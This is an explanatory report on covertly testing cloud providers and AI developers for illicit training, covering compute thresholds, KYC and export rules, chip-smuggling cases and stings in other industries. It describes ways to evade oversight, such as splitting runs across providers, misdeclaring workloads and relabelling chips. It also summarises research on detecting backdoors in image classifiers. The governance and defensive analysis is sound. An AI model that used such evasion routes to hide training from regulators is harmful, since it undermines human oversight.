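# Detecting Illicit AI Training by Covertly Testing Cloud Providers and Developers

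## What is covert testing for illicit AI training?

Covert testing for illicit AI training means posing as an ordinary customer, seller or recruit to find out whether someone could carry out prohibited AI training or is already doing so. The tester may be a regulator, a police officer, a researcher or a journalist. The target is usually a company that rents out AI chips, and sometimes one that builds AI models. "Illicit" covers training that breaks a law, a licence condition or an international agreement, as well as training that would break a proposed rule. Proposed rules make up a good part of the subject. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers how governments could detect training runs above an agreed size under treaties that do not yet exist.

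### Training runs and the chips they need

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The computer repeatedly takes a batch of data, makes a prediction (the forward pass), measures the error, then works back through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error (the backward pass). Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference and needs only the forward pass. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a training run takes far more computation than a single inference, but that most AI computation worldwide goes to inference because so many people use the models. Heavy use of AI chips in a data center is therefore not in itself a sign of training.

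Compute means processing power. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of compute and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the standard estimate that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a short word or a piece of one. The total is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

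A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in 100 days, which Seferis and Fist give as a typical duration, a developer would need about 29,000 such chips. The largest models also do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the model as well as the data across chips, which must constantly exchange partial results over very fast links. Developers therefore prefer one big connected cluster to the same number of chips in scattered places.

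### Why developers rent, and what the landlord can see

Few companies can afford to buy such a cluster outright. Seferis and Fist put the cost of training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) at around $100 million, based on 2024 estimates, and expect it to rise significantly. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host such a run. Meta, Google and Amazon own their compute. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most other developers rent it from a compute provider over the internet.

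Renting also gives a regulator more control over who uses a chip than a sale does. As GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* explains, export controls do little to limit who uses a chip after the manufacturer has sold it, but a provider that rents it out can keep checking its customer's identity and can cut off access.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used providers' privacy policies, public information and interviews with providers to work out how much a provider can learn about a customer's work.

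| Kind of information | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Signals from the whole cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
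| Signals from single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

A provider therefore knows well how much computation it has sold, but it knows less about who bought it and does not directly know what it is used for. It can try to infer from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a model or running one, a technique called workload classification. But it does not read the customer's code, and some providers sell "confidential" services designed so that they cannot.

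### Reporting thresholds and KYC checks

Rules on AI training tend to depend on the size of the training run, because that is what the cloud provider can measure. A reporting threshold is the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which someone must report a run to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and no longer in force, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for most models.

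A threshold works alongside a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the provider establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Banks have done this for decades to keep out money launderers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require it of companies that rent out AI compute on a large scale. The provider would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who holds at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it. It would check the answers against government registries and ask in broad terms what the compute was for. It would report customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as a company whose funding has no clear source or one that wants far more compute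 than leading models normally need. It would also keep monitoring how much compute each customer used. Since providers bill by the chip-hour, they can convert the bill into FLOP, and Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

They acknowledge that the statement of purpose is the weak spot, because a provider can easily collect one but has trouble verifying it. A customer can also split a training run among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below the threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, by analogy with bank customers who break up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

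Another risk is that a rule exists but nobody follows it. Egan and Heim note that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. A regulator who reads only cloud providers' own paperwork could miss similar noncompliance for years, and posing as a customer is one way to find it sooner.

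### Testing the controls or catching an offender

People run covert tests for two quite different purposes, and loose use of the word "sting" blurs them.

A compliance test measures whether a provider's controls work. The tester doesn't need to suspect anyone. She picks providers by a neutral rule, brings each the same story, and counts how many refuse, ask questions or file a report. Suppose six of twenty providers approve an application they should have questioned. That is worth knowing even if all six are honest, because a salesperson may have skipped a form, or the form may have had no question about owners. The result also includes the fourteen that handled the application properly.

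A sting is meant to gather evidence against a particular person or firm. The investigator already suspects someone, perhaps a reseller who seems to be serving a banned customer, and gives that reseller the chance to do it again. She must be able to prove in court that the target understood what the buyer wanted and agreed to it. She must also avoid entrapment, in which agents of the state induce an offence that the accused would not otherwise have committed. If the target refuses, she learns little, because the target may be innocent or may have recognised a police officer.

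Confusing stings with compliance tests leads to mistaken conclusions. Stings can't be used to estimate an industry's failure rate, because investigators choose their targets on suspicion. A failed compliance test is poor evidence of guilt, because the customer was fictional and trained nothing illegal, and the provider may have broken no law where KYC checks are voluntary.

### The four forms

In a *test purchase*, the tester tries to buy or rent something that the seller should refuse, question or report. For example, a newly registered company with opaque funding asks to rent 10,000 AI chips from a provider for three months, and the tester records whether anyone asks who owns the company. Orders of this size usually go through a sales team, according to Egan and Heim, so the purchase would mostly test the provider's staff and procedures rather than a web form.

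In a *planted run*, a tester whom the provider has already accepted as a customer declares one kind of work, such as inference, then starts a harmless training job to see whether the provider's monitoring detects it. The tester acts as the evader described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a cloud tenant who disguises training as something else, but does so in a real data centre.

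A *sting on sellers or researchers* works like an ordinary police sting. An undercover officer tells a chip owner who is already under suspicion that she needs chips off the books for a secret project, or she offers a researcher a job on such a project.

The last form is the *anonymous purchase of a developer's model*. The tester opens an ordinary account with an AI company and measures what its model can do, for instance to see whether it has become much more capable than the company's declared training would explain. Because the purchase is anonymous, the company cannot prepare a special version for the inspector. The tester examines only the trained model, not the training itself. The results can therefore raise a suspicion but are unlikely to settle it, since better data or algorithms may also explain a jump in ability.

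The same form of test can serve different purposes. For example, a test purchase is a compliance test if it is made from every large provider in a country, but a sting if it is made from one provider after a tip-off.

### Where the idea comes from

Egan and Heim came close to proposing covert testing in 2023. Discussing customers who hide behind shell companies, they observed that few entities would be seeking very large amounts of compute in the near term, and suggested that a government enforcement team could consider "their own investigations and spot checks on companies". But these checks would target customers rather than providers, and Egan and Heim did not mention concealing who was asking. They also asked how a regulator would find out that a provider had failed to carry out the scheme, a question that a test purchase would answer. Their answers were outside expertise, rewards for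 whistleblowers, penalties, and perhaps officials who look for violations, for example by searching the dark web for people reselling compute.

A year later, Heim and colleagues argued that neither the US executive order nor the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, had developed practical means of enforcement such as "robust spot-checking", meaning randomised inspections. In inspections of this kind, the inspectors identify themselves.

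Work on international agreements mostly proposes methods other than covert testing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying such agreements. Its comparison lists whistleblower protections, human intelligence and interviews, and monitoring of researchers' employment as ways to find hidden computing capacity through human sources, but it has no row for test purchases or stings. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) favours financial and procurement intelligence, including audits of organisations that may have bought compute without disclosing it. The plainest mention of covert testing comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that favours a halt to the development of superintelligence. Its paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names sting operations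 as one of 28 candidate mechanisms.

### Has anyone done it?

No one appears to have publicly reported a covert test of a compute provider's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, or of its ability to notice prohibited training. A web search and two searches of research preprints found none. This is weak evidence that no such test has happened, because the searches did not cover news archives or older tests of web-hosting companies, and an agency that had tested providers quietly would have little reason to publish the results.

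*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work, though its experiment addresses a different problem. In its scenario, a consumer-protection authority poses as a customer and has a provider train an image classifier, using data and a training recipe that the authority already knows. The provider might insert a backdoor by adding unrelated pictures to the training data, so that the finished model puts them into a class of the provider's choosing. The authority cannot just repeat the training and compare the results, because two honest runs of the same recipe produce different parameters. Instead, it first trains fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some with backdoors. It then measures the distance between the provider's model and each clean one, and judges that the provider's model has a backdoor if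 the median distance exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold that best separates the clean models from the backdoored ones in its own pool, by maximising the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus one.

The method often separated clean models from poisoned ones completely, and worked most reliably when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the provider trains on deliberately distorted inputs. But this was a research scenario, not a test of an operating company, and it covered only image classifiers. The roles are also reversed, since Berta and colleagues want to catch a provider who cheats the customer, while a planted run tests whether the provider would catch a customer who cheats. The design still carries over, in that the tester knows the truth about the job in advance and can therefore mark the outcome right or wrong.

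Two other pieces of work resemble covert testing but differ from it. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, rates GPU clouds by testing them from the customer's side in audit, performance and reliability phases, using dozens of benchmarks and simulated hardware failures. It measures service quality, and because it also interviews the providers, its testing is not very covert. Reuters reported that Chinese entities were using Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds to access advanced chips that the US bars companies from selling to China. Its reporters read more than 50 public tender documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, and did not pose as customers.

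## Which rules could such a test check, and how have breaches come to light?

A covert test can expose a breach only if the tested company is bound by a relevant rule. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union bans training runs above a certain size. American rules mostly restrict who may use advanced American chips, and EU law requires developers of very large models to notify the authorities. So a provider that rents 30,000 chips to an unknown start-up without asking any questions may have broken no law, depending on where the chips are and who owns the start-up.

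### Reporting and identity checks in the United States

Executive Order 14110 came closest to a general American rule on AI training. Developers had to report current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but they did not need permission for them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no similar federal threshold appears to have replaced it.

The order also helped to produce a draft rule that a test purchase could have checked almost line by line. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to identify every foreign customer before opening an account. The provider would have collected the customer's name, address, beneficial owners, source of payment, contact details and IP addresses, then verified the identities of the customer and the owners through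 documents or other means. It would also have needed written procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer it could not verify. The rule did not cover customers with only American owners, but the provider would have had to take reasonable care to check that customers who claimed to be American really were. A separate section covered the reporting of large training runs.

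A tester with a foreign shell company could have compared a provider's behaviour with each of these requirements. But Commerce seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as a proposal, and it rested on two executive orders, one of which was 14110. An American provider that skips these questions today may be careless, and may violate sanctions law by serving certain customers, but it has no general duty to identify who rents its chips.

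### Promises attached to exported chips

Export law goes further, though only for chips that leave the country. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, relaxed its policy on selling chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. In return, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify several things about the data centre that will receive the chips.

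The exporter must submit a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which must keep military users, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies from using the chips over the internet. It must also list any intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or that have a parent company there. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give the weights (parameters) of any model trained on them to a user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

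These last conditions are unusual because they apply to the trained model as well as the chip. They still allow training, including by Chinese companies, as long as the exporter has disclosed the users and none of them is on the forbidden list. BIS intends to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but that wording leaves unclear whether its officials may pose as customers.

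These rules may bind few data centres. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia told investors in late 2026 it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the agency collects comments.

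The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of computing capacity. The rule also covers access by companies headquartered in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo, and by subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these places.

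A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At the sustained rate assumed earlier for a typical chip, 400 trillion operations a second, 760 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP of the old reporting order.

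Suppliers must do much of the checking. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier must obtain information about how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the data centre itself needs BIS's authorisation if it starts to provide capacity on this scale to a Chinese company after the chips have arrived. The rule also covers indirect customers, so renting to a Singaporean firm counts if that firm trains models for a Chinese one.

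A covert tester could apply to a Malaysian data centre for 1,000 chips in the name of a company with an unexplained owner, and see whether anyone asks about that owner. A data centre that didn't ask would probably not have broken the rules, because the customer was fictional, but its suppliers might be in an awkward position if they had relied on its assurances.

The rule's threshold applies to one data centre or to "linked" ones, which Holland & Knight describes as sites networked so that they operate as a single pooled resource. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over three of its connected buildings. But a customer who rents 700 chips from each of three unrelated providers seems to stay under the threshold at every one. No single provider would see this compute structuring.

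The other is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users. Katten stresses that systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify, and that the supplier must file details of the customer and the capacity with BIS. Whether the arrangement needs a licence therefore depends on the purpose of the computation. A customer could declare a recommender system but train a language model, and a provider who checked only ownership documents would not notice. Katten also found that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption, because it gives operators who serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

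### Is it lawful to rent chips abroad to a Chinese company?

BIS had advised that providing computing capacity did not count as shipping anything to the user, and so fell outside the export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this advice "widely cited". Cloud companies had based their compliance on it for nearly twenty years, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

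Whether renting computing capacity to a Chinese company requires a licence now depends on how much the company rents and on its share of the data centre. A company that is not blacklisted or a military user can apparently still rent a modest amount without anyone needing a licence. Above 12 million TPP, a licence is required, and BIS decides case by case. BIS also holds that an older control already applies if the Chinese company bought the chips, directly or through others, or uses more than half of the data centre's computing capacity. A data centre with 100 chips could therefore need a licence because a Chinese tenant used 60 of them, even though 60 chips are far below the new threshold.

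The older control dates from 2023 and covers exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that BIS clarified in May 2026 that this includes foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The November rule adds that the control has always covered majority remote users, which surprised much of the industry. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the claim as retroactive and notes that the 2023 text did not expressly mention delivering computing as a service. BIS is inviting self-reports from companies that read the control more narrowly.

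It is unclear whether a court would accept BIS's reading. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one to regulate this kind of service. The House passed the bill 369–22 on 12 January 2026, but it had not cleared the Senate by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Three other bills were further along. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill. These cover sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and tracking where chips go, so even if they pass, regulation of chip rentals will still depend mainly on the November rule. Separately, ABP Live relays a CNBC report that Nvidia would refuse to sell to customers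 who rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have a 90-day transition period, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. An investigator who found such an arrangement in December 2026 would not yet have found a breach of the new rule, though she might have found a breach of the older control as BIS now reads it.

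### Notification in the EU and a proposed ban

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer then has further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, but may continue training.

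The notification duty falls on the developer, not on the company that rents out the chips. A test purchase from a European cloud provider might show that a stranger can obtain enough compute for a notifiable run, but the provider would not breach this duty by supplying it. To catch a developer who failed to notify, an investigator needs evidence about the model or its training.

MIRI's draft international agreement, which no government has adopted, would monitor training above 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴, whoever the developer was. The table converts each threshold into the number of chips a developer would need to reach it in 100 days, at 400 trillion operations a second per chip.

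| Size of training run | Chips needed for 100 days | What happens above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | Monitoring, under MIRI's draft agreement |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | Ban, under MIRI's draft agreement |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | Developer notifies the European Commission (in force) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | Developer reported to the US government (revoked) |

MIRI's ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the old American reporting threshold and well below the amount of computing that a Chinese company can rent today without a licence. About 760 H200s could perform that much computation in 38 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find clusters of a few hundred chips, and orders of that size attract far less attention than an order for 29,000. But the ban would apply to training itself, so a provider's ability to recognise training, which has little legal consequence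 under most current rules, would matter a great deal.

### Tenders, trade records and loan documents

No one has published a covert test, so the evidence of hidden access comes from journalists and export investigators. Journalists have relied mostly on documents that companies and universities filed for other reasons.

In one of the Chinese tenders that Reuters read in 2024, Shenzhen University reported paying 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's restricted A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through an intermediary for an unspecified project. At the low price of two dollars per chip-hour, the money would have paid for roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, a five-thousandth of the American reporting threshold then in force. Amazon said that it complied with US law, which was probably true given BIS's advice at the time. The tenders did not show that anyone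 had broken a rule or trained a large model.

The largest case concerns **Megaspeed**, a cloud company in Singapore that began as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming company. US officials began investigating it in 2024 because they suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list a month later. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), a blog post relaying a government statement, adds that BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. No findings from that inspection seem to be public.

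The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) says the department is likely to refuse such licences. The listing also covers six other companies, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba.

But a listing does not establish that a company has diverted chips. The filing refers to a "significant risk" that the companies are "being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips. The criminal investigation into Megaspeed remains open.

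More specific evidence came from loan documents found by Bloomberg. Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, a Chinese company, had pledged its servers as collateral and so had to describe them. Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* reports that the documents listed 22 Dell servers with H800 chips, which had been sold to a cloud company in Singapore, and 52 Super Micro servers with H100 or H200 chips. The servers were in a Shanghai facility that Megaspeed had shown to its investors in 2024 as its largest.

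The list of servers is better evidence than a customer's answers on a KYC form, because a borrower that lists servers it does not have is deceiving a lender that can check. The connection to Megaspeed is less certain. Alice Huang founded Shanghai Longteng but had left by 2017, when a woman Bloomberg identified as her sister became the majority owner, and the filings do not show whether Alice Huang helped obtain the chips.

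**Aivres.** Trade records supplied the main evidence about Aivres, a Californian server maker with a Chinese parent, Inspur. The US government blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. The Californian subsidiary is not on the blacklist, and it later changed its name to Aivres. The New York Times analysed export records and found that Aivres had shipped at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Outlook India, citing a CBS News investigation that drew on this analysis, reports that about $3 billion of this was for computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These computers went to Megaspeed and another company, Aolani, in Malaysia.

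Shipping records like these are hard to dispute on who sent how much to whom, but they do not show who later logged in to the machines. The shipments were not necessarily illegal, because the general licence requirement for Malaysia came only with the November 2026 rule. Neither Outlook India nor Tom's Hardware includes a reply from Aivres.

**RiCloud.** CBS News also used corporate filings and court records to trace the ownership of RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, to its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, which is based in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was founded. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky, for $120 million. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips, easily enough to put a Chinese company over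 12 million TPP if it were the eventual user.

Nobody has shown that it was. The US government has accused neither RiCloud nor Yuxing of wrongdoing, and Nvidia records its sales to RiCloud as American sales. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* calls RiCloud and Aivres "fronts" for Chinese companies, but the ownership records alone do not establish this. It also reports that the whisky importer moved into AI in 2025 and has since committed to data-centre deals worth up to $598 million. The deal is still a useful model for a test purchase, because a company with no history in computing asked for thousands of the most advanced chips and got them. The filings do not show what RiCloud asked it beforehand.

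### Have undercover agents helped to catch chip smugglers?

Prosecutors have had more success against physical chip smuggling than against remote access. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) summarises three American cases.

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, targeted a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to the charges, the network used straw purchasers who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand, and shipping papers described the chips as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". One defendant, who had received more than $50 million in transfers from China,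 pleaded guilty.

The *Janford Realtor* case of November 2025 involves a Florida front company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. Prosecutors allege that its operators ordered chips and drew up fake contracts with customers in Malaysia and Thailand, while nearly $4 million arrived from China.

The third case, *ALX Solutions*, concerns a Californian company founded 20 days after the US began to require licences for the chips it sold. The company listed freight forwarders as the final users of its shipments, and it received money from companies that were not supposed to be receiving any goods. It also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. In these checks, officials openly verify that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork.

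Morrison Foerster does not mention an undercover agent in any of the three cases. It says such cases can begin with end-use checks, the detention of cargo at ports or reports from whistleblowers. The omission is weak evidence that no agents were involved, because the firm summarizes each case in a paragraph or two for readers who want compliance advice. An undercover purchase would more likely appear in the complaints and plea agreements. Tom's Hardware also refers to nine more people indicted in 2026. It is unclear whether any of these prosecutions, including Operation Gatekeeper, involved undercover work.

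Smuggling cases are also easier to prove than illicit training would be. A prosecutor can show a jury a relabelled box, a false customs code and a payment from the wrong company. The offence is complete once the chip leaves without a licence, whatever its new owner does with it.

### What the chips were computing

The documents in these cases exposed owners, shipments and access, but seldom indicated what the chips computed. Even the Shanghai loan filings, the most detailed of them, do not show this. The 74 servers would hold 592 chips if each had the usual eight. Working together at 400 trillion operations a second each, these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's ban would begin, in about seven weeks. The inventory that Shanghai Longteng gave its lender would be the same if the chips had spent that time answering questions for a chatbot.

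This gap matters little under American export law, where the offence lies in who obtained the chips or access to them, but it would be decisive under a limit on training. Better searches of company registers and customs data would help investigators find the 592 chips, though they would still have to establish what was running on them.

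## How well has covert testing worked in other regulated markets?

Covert tests in other markets have repeatedly shown that a stranger with a weak cover story can buy things that sellers should refuse to sell them. The tests have been much less successful at getting these weaknesses fixed. The best-documented ones concern radioactive material, synthetic DNA and shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide their owners. Each tested a decision made at the point of sale, as a test purchase from a cloud provider would.

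### Radioactive material

Hospitals and industrial firms use radioactive sources to treat cancer, sterilise instruments and find flaws in welds. A terrorist could put the same sources in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with conventional explosives. In the United States, a buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in most states, from a state regulator. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has reported on three undercover tests of this licensing system.

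The controls depend on quantity, much as rules on AI training do. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) explains that category 3 starts at the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone who handles it. Category 2 starts at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times. Before selling a category 1 or 2 quantity, the seller must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or in an online system. For category 3, the seller may accept a copy of the licence instead.

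In the first test, in 2007, the investigators' company consisted of a postal box. The NRC gave it a licence within a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. Senator Norm Coleman said that nobody at the NRC had checked whether the company was real, and that an official had even helped fill in the application. Woodward (2017), in *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*, notes that this licence was for category 4, an amount unlikely to injure anyone permanently. It let the company buy only five moisture gauges, of a kind used in construction. The investigators removed the limit from a copy of the licence, and could then have bought as many as 45 gauges from two suppliers. Edward McGaffigan, an NRC commissioner, said "We've fixed the problem," because applicants would now have to receive a visit or come to the NRC's offices.

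GAO tested that fix in 2015. It rented vacant premises for three fictitious companies, did not try to make them look like working businesses, and applied for licences to hold a source just below category 2. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that two of the three regulators visited and refused. The third, a state regulator, worked under much the same guidance. But its reviewer accepted the company's assurances and issued the licence at the end of the visit, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The state later concluded that the reviewer had not followed all of its procedures.

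The investigators then used the real licence to order one source and an altered copy to order another from a different seller. Both sellers gave quotes and were ready to deliver, but GAO did not complete the purchases. Together, the two sources would have made up a category 2 quantity.

For the third test, published in 2022, GAO bypassed the licensing offices. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes how GAO set up five shell companies with websites but no premises, and forged licences from images it found on the internet. Two American sellers accepted the forgeries and shipped category 3 sources. The investigators refused each shipment on delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or seller.

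A foreign seller, however, contacted the state regulator, which recognised the licence as a fake and alerted the FBI, and GAO abandoned the purchase. GAO points out that American rules did not require the seller to check and that checking was against its financial interest. Two of GAO's three attempts ended in a sale, but this is not a failure rate for the industry, because GAO looked for sellers that could supply what it wanted and did not draw a sample.

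The NRC agreed that sellers should verify category 3 licences, but it declined to order them to do so immediately. In a June 2022 letter, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Comments on Draft Government Accountability Office Report GAO-22-103441*, it argued that GAO had considered the consequences of a dirty bomb but not its likelihood. The NRC had found only four thefts or acts of sabotage or vandalism involving category 3 material since 1990, and the material was recovered in three of them.

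Those figures are a weak answer to GAO's finding, because someone who buys a source with a forged licence has not stolen it and may never appear in the records. GAO expected a category 3 dirty bomb to cause hundreds of deaths from evacuations and billions of dollars in damage, but the NRC counts only prompt deaths and immediate injuries from radiation when it decides how much security a source needs. Both agencies accepted that the purchases had happened but disagreed about how much they mattered, and GAO could not have settled that disagreement by making more purchases.

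### DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer parallel to cloud providers, because in the United States they check their customers mostly by choice. A careful supplier compares each genetic sequence ordered with those of known pathogens and toxins before making it. If it finds a match, it asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a test of these checks to a Senate committee in July 2024 (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*). He said that his team, with the FBI's approval, placed orders with 38 suppliers for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people. The buyer gave a false name, falsely claimed to work for an organisation that had no laboratory, and had no connection with influenza research.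 Thirty-six of the suppliers shipped the order.

Esvelt told the senators that everything his team and the suppliers did was legal, and that the industry's trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had asked Congress for regulation. In his view, suppliers don't want to sell harmful DNA to the wrong people, but have nobody to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

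The consortium nevertheless called the study misleading. It said that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a review of the field, reports that twelve of the companies were consortium members.

This is hard to reconcile with Esvelt's testimony. A supplier that saw a link to a well-known MIT laboratory might reasonably have shipped the order, while one that saw only a pseudonym and an organisation without a laboratory should have asked questions. Whether a supplier was wrong to ship depends on exactly what it saw, so a covert tester would benefit from keeping a complete record of what each supplier was shown.

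The team had also disguised the orders. According to the review, suppliers should have flagged an open request for the virus's genome under the procedures of the time. The result of 36 out of 38 therefore measures how suppliers responded to disguised orders. It doesn't show that nearly all of them would sell the virus to anyone who asked.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt first released their results in May 2024. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), says that people in the field "hotly debated" the methodology of a 2025 study with a similar finding, which may be the journal version of the same test. The essay adds that several unpublished studies, designed with industry and government, support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. These lend the finding some support, but outsiders can't check them. The essay also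 says that its writers had a short piece of the Ebola virus's genome shipped to a coworking office in 2025 without being asked any questions.

### The EBRC stress tests

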